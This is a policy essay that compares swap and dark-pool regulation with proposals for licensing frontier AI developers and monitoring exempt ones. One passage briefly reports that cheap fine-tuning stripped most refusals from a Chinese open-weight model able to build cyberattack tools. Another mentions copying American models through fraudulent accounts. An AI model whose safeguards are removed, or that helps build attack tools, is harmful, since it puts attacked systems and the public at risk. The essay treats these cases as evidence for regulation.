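A firm must register as a swap dealer if its dealing over 12 months exceeds $8 billion in notional value, the sum on which the parties calculate their payments. The threshold was due to fall to $3 billion, but the CFTC fixed it permanently at $8 billion in November 2018, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *CFTC Adopts Permanent $8 Billion Swap Dealer De Minimis Threshold* (2018). PolicyRisk's *SEC Mulls Lower Thresholds for Major Swap Dealer Regulations* (2026) reports that the SEC's separate threshold for swaps based on individual securities is still due to fall to $3 billion. A temporary SEC exemption keeps it at $8 billion until May 2028.

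A firm's total depends on which swaps it has to count. Suppose the London affiliate deals in $5 billion of swaps with US customers and $30 billion with Europeans. If its parent guarantees them all, the affiliate counts $35 billion and must register. If there is no guarantee and the affiliate is not a significant risk subsidiary, it counts only the $5 billion and stays below the threshold. Lawmakers writing a revenue test for AI developers would face a similar choice between counting a foreign developer's worldwide sales and counting only its sales in their country.

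### Swap platforms and the move to Europe

Since February 2014, US persons have had to trade the most common interest rate swaps on regulated platforms. Customers requesting a price there had to ask at least two dealers, and later at least three. *Centralized Trading, Transparency and Interest Rate Swap Market Liquidity* (Benos, Payne and Vasios, 2018) uses 628,896 trade reports from before and after the change to compare dollar swaps with euro swaps. About 80% of the euro swaps were between two non-US parties, whom the rule did not cover.

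Customers trading dollar swaps benefited. Prices for the same contract on the same day became 12% to 19% less scattered than in euro swaps, which saved customers about $3 million to $6 million a day. The share of customers using only one dealer fell from about 28% to 8%. The platforms chose which contracts the rule covered and picked ones that were already easy to trade, which might bias the result. A comparison with dollar swaps outside the rule gave weaker results, perhaps because the benefits spread to those swaps too.

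In euro swaps, trades between US and non-US parties fell from 20% of volume to 5%. Dealers caused all of this drop by changing which office handled their trades with one another, while customers did not move their trading. Dealers with large desks both in the United States and elsewhere raised the share of interdealer trading they put through their non-US desks from 75% to 95%. Benos and colleagues think the dealers wanted to keep control over whom they traded with, which would help them shut out new competitors, but say the evidence is not direct proof.

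Dollar swaps stayed because a US party was on at least one side of about 80% of trades, so dealers could not easily avoid the rule. The researchers wrote in a VoxEU article that they expected the split in euro swaps to shrink or disappear once Europe adopted similar rules, which it did in January 2018.

Likewise, an AI licence should be most effective when developers need customers in the country that issues it. A training run has no customers, so it would be easier to move abroad.

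### Four legal hooks

A law can apply to cross-border activity because of where the firm is based, where the activity occurs, where the customer is or who bears the risk, and the swap rules have used all four grounds.

| Legal hook | Use in swap rules | Home company trains abroad | Foreign developer serves home users online | Home company runs foreign open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the firm is based | US persons must use regulated platforms | Covers the parent, and subsidiaries if the law includes them | Does not apply | Covers the user but not the developer |
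| Where the activity occurs | 2013 advice on swaps arranged in the US | Does not apply | Applies if the model runs on servers at home | Covers use but not training |
| Where the customer is | Foreign dealers count swaps with US customers | Applies once the company sells at home | Applies | Weak if nobody sells the model |
| Who bears the risk | Guarantees and significant risk subsidiaries | Applies through ownership and control | Applies in theory | Applies in theory, but the developer is out of reach |

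Location is the easiest of these to change. In November 2013 the CFTC's staff advised that a foreign dealer that regularly used staff in the United States to arrange swaps had to follow US rules for those swaps, even if the other party was also foreign. The CFTC's staff suspended the advice for many dealers within two weeks and withdrew it in 2020. An AI company could similarly rent a data centre abroad and direct the training run from California. A law that covered only runs on domestic computers would miss this, so it should also cover anyone who directs a run from within the country.

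The company might instead give the project to a foreign subsidiary. If the law covered subsidiaries only when the parent "operated" the model, lawyers would write contracts under which the parent did not, much as the banks deleted their guarantees. It would be better to cover any subsidiary that the parent owns, funds or directs, or whose model weights the parent has a right to use. This rule would be harder to avoid, because a bank can keep its profits after deleting a guarantee, while a developer that gives up ownership and all rights to a model loses most of the reason to train it.

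**Serving users from abroad.** The customer's location is the natural basis for jurisdiction in this case. The EU AI Act already applies to models that foreign companies place on the EU market. A regulator could require foreign developers to get a licence before selling access to domestic customers, and order payment firms and app stores to stop dealing with unlicensed ones. Some individuals would disguise their location, but large businesses would be less likely to risk it.

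Risk alone is a poor basis for jurisdiction over activity abroad, because AI can harm a country that has no contractual or ownership ties to the developer. A pathogen designed with a foreign model could spread to any country, so a literal risk test would let every government license every powerful model in the world. Tarbert recalls that CFTC commissioner Jill Sommers made a similar complaint about the agency's 2012 draft guidance, saying the staff seemed to be relying on an "Intergalactic Commerce Clause".

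### Foreign open-weight models run locally

Open weights are the hardest case because the developer may have no office, server or paying customer in the country. After a seven-month investigation of US companies' use of Chinese models, the Republican chairmen of two House committees warned that companies can rename these models and build them into other products, which makes the models hard to trace (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

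Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the House report's main figures. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading public library of open models over the previous year. Airbnb has an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer exchanges a day using versions of Alibaba's Qwen, which run on servers operated by US-based providers. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a contract with one. Anysphere built its main coding model on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model.

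No US law required an AI licence, so these companies were not avoiding one. The chairmen attributed adoption to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a million tokens of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Moonshot's Kimi K3, $4.40 from Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If a licence had raised Fable's price by 10%, Fable would have cost 63 times as much as DeepSeek's model instead of 57 times.

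Companies divide work among models because the models are not equally good. DoorDash's technology chief said the company gave Kimi "lower-level work", and Qwen was one of 13 models at Airbnb, according to the Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies*. Companies that wanted an open-weight model had fewer good American options, since the best American one ranked tenth in a comparison the chairmen cite, behind six Chinese models. A licence would affect buyers' choices mainly where two models were already close in price and quality.

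The danger is the same whatever companies' reasons for choosing the models. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, which makes GLM, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to the House report, work estimated to cost $4,400 cut the share of harmful requests that Zhipu's model refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. A US licensing requirement for developers would not have stopped the model's release.

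Chinese models may not remain freely downloadable. The chairmen say that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, also expects the most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable. That would make the law easier to enforce, because a Chinese developer that sold access would have customers and contracts that a US regulator could reach.

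### Remedies and their limits

**Market access.** The law could require a licence from whoever first offers a foreign open-weight model as a commercial service at home, such as a cloud company that hosts it. The regulator would then have an applicant, and it could test the weights itself, since anyone can download them. One approval could cover every later user of the same version, much like the pre-release check for a domestic open-weight model. Honest companies would comply, but the rule would not stop criminals from running the same model privately. Companies also need to know what they are running, and the chairmen recommend a standard for tracing a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

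An outright ban would have the same weakness. In July the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models, but downloadable weights could make it almost impossible to enforce (Uko, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*). Remler (2026) argues in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* against both imposing a ban and ignoring the risks.

**Cloud providers.** A government could require its cloud companies to check who is renting large numbers of chips, including in their foreign data centres, and to refuse to host unlicensed training runs. This would cover a domestic developer that trained abroad on these companies' machines, but not one that used a foreign cloud or its own chips.

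A cloud rule would also do little about the use of finished models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each can hold it, whereas training a frontier model can take 10,000 chips or more. A threshold low enough to cover customers renting eight chips would include a huge number of ordinary customers.

**Procurement bans.** The chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Governments can enforce these bans through contracts, and suppliers that want federal work may drop the models from their other products too. But private use elsewhere would remain legal.

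Replacement costs are a reason to act early. The chairmen point to the $5 billion programme that Congress funded to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from US phone networks. DoorDash, however, said that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. A ban by nationality serves a different purpose from a licence. It may protect against spying or hidden instructions, but it excludes harmless Chinese models and allows dangerous ones from anywhere else.

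Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts compliance with another country's rules if they achieve similar results. The CFTC does this for some foreign swap dealers. It saves firms from meeting two sets of requirements, but the details of an agreement can undermine that benefit. After the United States and the EU agreed in 2017 to recognise each other's trading venues, an official said European firms were reluctant to use the deal because they might have to register in both places, according to Risk.net's *CFTC rethinks de minimis swaps threshold for non-US firms*.

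AI laws are converging in some respects. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that US state laws and the EU share requirements for safety plans, risk assessment and risk reduction, although the EU covers more kinds of harm. Regulators cannot recognise each other's approvals until countries license developers, but they could begin by accepting each other's test results for the same model and the same dangers. Each regulator would need to be able to stop accepting another's results, or developers would apply wherever the tests were easiest.

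The leaders of the G20 group of large economies agreed on swap reforms in 2009. Ten years later, 16 jurisdictions had comprehensive collateral rules in force, according to the CFTC. That is good progress for international regulation, but an AI agreement would be harder to reach and to check. The governments that agreed on swap reforms had just been through the same crisis, and none expected a military advantage from weak collateral rules.

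Governments are more likely to reach a narrow agreement than to adopt a common licence. They might agree to ban publishing a model's weights if the model shows dangerous hacking or biological skills on a shared test. China has its own reasons to want this, because anyone can use a published model to attack Chinese banks and hospitals too.

### Would licensing at home hand the lead to other countries?

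Between 2010 and 2013 the five largest US banks met the CFTC more than 300 times, and the industry warned that the swap rules would cripple its ability to compete abroad. The warning had some basis, since dealers did move their trading of euro swaps with each other away from US desks. But the same banks kept much of the business through their foreign offices, and American customers got better prices for dollar swaps.

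The argument is more serious for AI. A developer waiting for approval earns nothing from its new model, while a foreign competitor can sell a similar one and spend the income on developing the next. If that continued, the leading models would come from countries that don't require a licence, and the home government would lose both an industry and its influence over safety. The House report shows that American companies will readily use a foreign model that is cheap and good enough.

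A market-access rule would partly address this concern by requiring foreign developers to get the same licence to sell in the United States, though it would not help American companies competing in Brazil or India. The American lead also depends on things a licence need not weaken, such as investment, skilled staff and the chips that export limits make harder for China to buy. Some licence conditions could protect the lead. The chairmen say that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the output of American models and copy their abilities, so a duty to detect such copying and secure model weights would help the companies that had to comply.

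How much a licence delays developers depends heavily on which step needs approval. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of foreign ones and each review takes three months. If only release needs approval, a developer can train its next model during the review. Each model reaches the public three months late, but the delay does not grow. If the developer has to stop for three months before every training run, it loses three months of its lead with each generation and has none left after two. A training licence should therefore let developers apply while they are still preparing the run.

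Even if a licence did not reduce the United States' lead, it would protect the public only until a foreign developer published an equally dangerous model. In hacking, that took about five months, from Mythos Preview in April to Zhipu's model in September. Software companies can fix many flaws in five months if they have early access to the restricted model. The same delay would be much less useful against a model that helps someone design a pathogen, because vaccines and other defences usually take longer to prepare.

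## Keeping exempt activity visible to the regulator

A regulator can't withdraw an exemption from a firm that has become too large or too dangerous unless it knows what the firm is doing. The SEC exempted alternative trading systems from exchange registration in 1998, but FINRA did not publish how much each one traded until 2014, and the SEC did not require public descriptions of how they worked until 2018. In the meantime, several dark pool operators misled their customers, some for years.

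### What regulators could see of dark pools

Under the 1998 rules, an operator had to describe its system to the SEC on Form ATS at least 20 days before opening. The SEC's *Regulation of NMS Stock Alternative Trading Systems* (2018) explains that the form covered the types of customer, any differences in their access, and the procedures for entering and executing orders. The form did not need the SEC's approval, and the SEC kept it confidential. Every quarter the operator also had to file Form ATS-R, which listed its customers, the securities they had traded and the total volume in each category of security.

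Broker-dealers had to report their off-exchange trades, but a firm could use the same identifying code for its dark pool and the rest of its business, so the public could not reliably tell which pool had handled a trade.

These reports did not match the rule they were meant to support. The 5% threshold in Regulation ATS applied to each company's shares and used monthly volumes, whereas Form ATS-R gave quarterly totals for whole categories. Suppose a broker's dark pool and dealing desk together reported 700,000 of the 10 million shares traded in a company each day. The pool would be above the threshold if it handled 600,000 of them and below it if it handled 400,000, but the trade reports could look the same in both cases. FINRA therefore could not tell from the reports whether a pool had passed the threshold, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory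 Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2013). The threshold was 15 years old by then. Inspectors could examine a pool's own daily records, but only one pool at a time.

In 2010 FINRA offered to publish the daily volumes of dark pools that volunteered, but more than three years later none had, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2014). The same order approved a compulsory scheme. From May 2014 every alternative trading system had to report its weekly volume in each security, and in June FINRA began publishing the figures for shares. It delayed publication by two weeks for the largest companies' shares and four weeks for the rest, to avoid revealing anyone's current trading. From February 2015 each system also needed its own code for trade reports (SEC).

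The new duty put little extra burden on operators, because they already had to keep the data. Several firms that commented wanted FINRA to go further than the rule, which FINRA called a first step. The New York Stock Exchange pointed out that alternative trading systems handled about 14% of volume, while other dark venues handled more than 22%.

### Five operators that misled their customers

A regulator can't tell from a pool's trading volume whether it treats its customers honestly. Pipeline, which opened in 2004, told institutions that it matched their orders with those of other customers, but a trading firm owned by Pipeline's parent company filled the vast majority of the orders. That firm tried to predict what customers wanted and traded in the same direction elsewhere before trading with them. Pipeline paid $1 million and two executives paid $100,000 each, according to the SEC's *Alternative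 Trading System Agrees to Settle Charges That It Failed to Disclose* (2011).

UBS offered an order type that let some traders price orders in fractions of a cent, which put them ahead of customers who used legal whole-cent prices. It pitched the order type almost exclusively to market makers and high-frequency traders. UBS also took about 30 months to tell all its customers about a feature that shielded certain orders from those traders. The SEC (2015) announced that UBS paid $14.4 million.

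ITG claimed to trade only on its customers' behalf, but it ran a secret desk that traded for ITG itself. For eight months in 2010 the desk watched live feeds of customers' orders. For example, if the highest public bid was $49.98, the lowest offer was $50.02, and the desk saw that a customer was buying, it could buy shares on a public market at $49.98 and sell them to the customer in ITG's dark pool at $50.02. ITG admitted wrongdoing and paid $20.3 million, including a penalty more than eight times the $2.1 million the desk had taken in (SEC, 2015). It later paid another $12 million in a separate SEC case.

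Barclays promised to "continuously police" its dark pool for predatory traders and to run weekly surveillance reports, but did not do so as promised. It also moved some aggressive traders into its least aggressive categories, so customers who had chosen to avoid them traded with them. Barclays admitted wrongdoing and paid $70 million, split between the SEC and New York's attorney general. Credit Suisse paid the same two authorities $84.3 million. It had claimed to score traders objectively every month, accepted more than 117 million illegally priced orders, and sent confidential order information to its other systems. The SEC's *Barclays, Credit Suisse Charged With Dark Pool Violations* (2016) describes both settlements.

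None of the five pools was a licensed exchange, but their operators still had to follow broker-dealer rules and the conditions of their exemption. The SEC charged all five with breaking those conditions and with making misleading statements under general securities law. It also charged Barclays under a rule on how broker-dealers control access to markets. The SEC's right to inspect mattered too, because its examinations led to the UBS and Credit Suisse cases. If an exempt AI developer had no AI-specific duties, a regulator might still be able to sue it for fraud, but would have no routine way to discover the fraud.

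Confidential filing did not prevent the misconduct. Pipeline, UBS and ITG all left important facts out of their forms, and the customers who might have noticed the omissions could not read the forms. The SEC (2012) also charged eBX, another operator, with letting an outside firm use customers' confidential trading data without telling all of those customers.

### How Form ATS-N responds to those cases

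The SEC's *Regulation of NMS Stock Alternative Trading Systems* (2015) acknowledged that the rules for these systems had stayed largely the same for seventeen years. In July 2018 the SEC adopted Form ATS-N, a much longer form that replaced Form ATS for systems that trade listed shares. Existing systems had to file it by 8 February 2019. Most of the topics on the new form, which the SEC (2018) lists, correspond to something that had gone wrong.

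| What the operator must disclose | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Whether its own desks and affiliates trade in the pool, and whether customers can refuse to trade with them | Pipeline's affiliate and ITG's secret desk |
| Who can see confidential orders, and how the operator protects them | ITG's live feeds; 103 UBS employees with improper access |
| Each type of order, how the pool ranks it and whether all customers can use it on the same terms | UBS's fraction-of-a-cent orders |
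| How it sorts customers into groups and lets them avoid one another | The categories and scores at Barclays and Credit Suisse |
| Which price feeds it uses | Barclays' claim to use only fast feeds, when some were slower |
| Fees, and any trading statistics it gives to customers | Customers' difficulty in comparing pools |

Anyone can read the completed form on the SEC's website. The operator must file important changes 30 days before making them. The old form only notified the SEC, but the SEC can declare the new one ineffective after giving the operator a hearing. If the SEC does nothing, the form takes effect when the review period ends.

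A yes-or-no question on a public form about whether affiliates trade in the pool leaves less room for a vague answer. The form would not have stopped a determined liar, since Pipeline was already making false statements in public. On the cover page of *Form ATS-N*, the SEC warns that intentional misstatements may be crimes and states that it has not checked the filing's accuracy. The SEC estimates that a first filing takes 128.4 hours, which at $150 an hour would cost about $19,000.

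The form covers only alternative trading systems, so it misses the dealers that handled about four-fifths of off-exchange volume in 2025. An AI law could repeat this mistake if it required reports only from developers that claimed a particular exemption. A developer whose models fell outside the definition of a frontier model, or that never released anything, would then report nothing.

### Four duties for exempt AI developers

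The duties below would apply to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and does not need a licence, whatever the reason. The costs are rough estimates.

| Duty | What it would reveal | Cost to the developer | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Who the developers are, who owns them and whom to call in an emergency | A few hours a year | Cloud providers, company registries |
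| Report training compute and spending | Large runs, including those for in-house models, and how close each developer is to the licensing threshold | A few days a year | Cloud providers for compute, auditors for spending |
| Report serious incidents | Stolen weights, loss of control over a model, serious misuse | Little, unless something goes wrong | Employees, customers, security firms |
| Make only truthful public statements about safety | Gaps between a developer's promises and its practice | Legal review of its claims | Inspectors with access to internal records, outside researchers |

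Registration matters most, because a regulator cannot inspect or warn a company it has never heard of. The compute report would supply the data for every other decision about the threshold. It should use the same units as the legal test, which Form ATS-R did not. If a licence depends on compute per model and on spending over 36 months, developers should report those two figures. Each model should also have its own identifying number, as each dark pool has had since 2015, so that officials can trace a stolen model to the training run that produced it.

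A duty to make truthful statements would cover conduct like that in the Barclays case, which was largely about promises of surveillance that the company did not keep. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI developers have a similar problem. Its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* alleges that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. A company can change a policy without lying about it, but the duty would apply if it kept advertising a test that it no longer ran.

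Cloud providers could help to find developers that had not registered. A training run of 10^25 operations would take about 290,000 chip-days on chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 5,000 of them would need 58 days. The law could require cloud providers to report any customer that used half that amount, or 145,000 chip-days, within three months, which is equivalent to about 1,600 chips running continuously. This threshold would catch a developer that split a run equally between two providers. Many of the reported customers would be running finished models instead of training new ones, so the regulator would have to ask them which they were doing.

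Cloud records would not cover a company that trained in its own data centres. Some cloud companies also develop models or invest in developers, and might be slow to report themselves or their partners. In both cases, the regulator would need access to logs of what each group of chips was doing.

Auditors can compare reported spending with a company's accounts, but few of them can judge whether a training log is complete. The developer also usually chooses and pays its auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law published in August 2026, addresses the same conflict for private safety verifiers. It would route developers' fees through a fund run by the regulator and cap the share of revenue a verifier could earn from any one developer. The same rules would suit auditors of compute reports.

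### What current laws require below their top tier

California's law, New York's act and the proposed FRONTIER Act all require incident reports from developers below their top tiers. California also bars these developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The three measures are much weaker at revealing that a developer exists. Under the FRONTIER Act, a laboratory that spent $3 billion but sold nothing would not have to register, so the government might first hear of it through a report that someone had stolen its weights. A developer that used fewer than 10^26 operations would not have to report even such a theft. The EU's notification duty begins at 10^25 operations, so the European Commission should learn of many models that are too small for the American laws, though perhaps not of those kept in-house.

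ARI's blueprint would require much more from the leading developers. They would file confidential reports every quarter on how far AI is automating their own research, and report any major change within four business days. Government examiners would test their models and inspect their safety practices. But the blueprint names duties only for developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

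This omission weakens one of the blueprint's better ideas. ARI expects improved methods to let developers match today's frontier models with less compute, and wants the regulator to adjust the threshold as that happens. The evidence would come mainly from developers below the threshold, who would not have to report anything. Short reports from those developers would take little effort and would let the regulator see when the threshold needed to change.

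### Trade secrets, false reports and staff

Knowing how much compute a developer uses for training can help competitors guess its methods and plans. FINRA dealt with a similar worry by delaying publication for a few weeks, but AI would need a longer delay because a training run can last for months. The regulator could keep exact compute and spending figures confidential and publish yearly totals in broad bands. There are so few developers that even a band might identify one of them, so the regulator would have to delay some figures longer.

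Other information should be public from the start, including which developers are exempt, on what conditions, and what they say about safety. Customers, employees and researchers can spot false claims only if they can read them. ARI similarly proposes quarterly reports that would be confidential apart from public summaries about safety, evaluation and oversight. The regulator should also avoid collecting details it doesn't need, such as full descriptions of security systems, because hackers would want them.

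Penalties for false reports must outweigh what a developer gains from lying. Suppose a developer could avoid a licence that costs $12 million a year by understating its compute, and had a one-in-five chance of being caught. A fine below $60 million would still leave it better off lying, on average. Pipeline's $1 million would not deter it, while the Barclays and Credit Suisse payments would be about the right size. Requiring a named executive to sign each report would also put that person at risk.

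Regulators should treat honest mistakes more leniently than lies, or developers will hide their mistakes. ARI would penalise knowingly false statements but protect a developer that finds and corrects its own errors in good faith. It would also never penalise a developer merely for a truthful disclosure. The regulator should still be able to act on any danger the disclosure reveals. For example, a developer that reports its model can design a pathogen should not be fined for saying so, but it may still have to suspend the model.

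A small agency could collect and review the reports. If 60 exempt developers filed every quarter and each filing took six hours to read, reading them would take 1,440 hours a year. Six detailed inspections of 300 hours each would bring the total to 3,240 hours, and two full-time employees could do most of that work. Testing models is much more demanding, and ARI wants dedicated funding and special hiring powers for it. A government that cannot yet afford many testers can still start a register, which would also help it decide what to test first.

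### Signs that an exemption is failing

Someone then has to look for patterns in the reports. Each sign below could have an innocent explanation, so it should prompt questions before it leads to a penalty or a change in the law.

| Sign | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many runs end just below the threshold | Developers are trimming runs to avoid a licence | A common budget or chip cluster happens to produce runs of that size |
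| Exempt models score as well as licensed ones on dangerous tasks | The threshold no longer tracks danger | The test is too easy to separate them |
| Cloud records show far more computing than developers report | Someone is hiding runs | The chips were serving customers |
| Exempt developers report almost no incidents | They are not looking, or not reporting | They have few users and low-risk models |
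| Several exempt developers share funders, staff or weights | One project has split itself up | Researchers often change jobs, and investors back several firms |
| In-house computing grows while releases fall | Developers are avoiding a licence that covers only release | Research is taking longer to produce a saleable model |

Clustering just below the threshold is difficult to prove with so few developers. If five of the year's twelve large runs finished between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, that could be chance. The regulator could learn more by asking developers for their planned compute before each run and comparing it with the final figure. Five runs planned at 1.2 × 10^26 that all stopped at 9.8 × 10^25 would be much stronger evidence of avoidance than the final figures alone. The developers might still have stopped because the models were no longer improving, which the regulator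 should be able to check in the training logs.

Low incident numbers are easy to misread as success. Suppose licensed developers report one serious incident a year for every two models in use, while exempt developers report none for their 30 models. At the licensed rate, the exempt developers would have reported about 15. Their models may be safer, or incidents may be going unreported, so the regulator should inspect a few exempt developers at random before concluding that the exemption is working.
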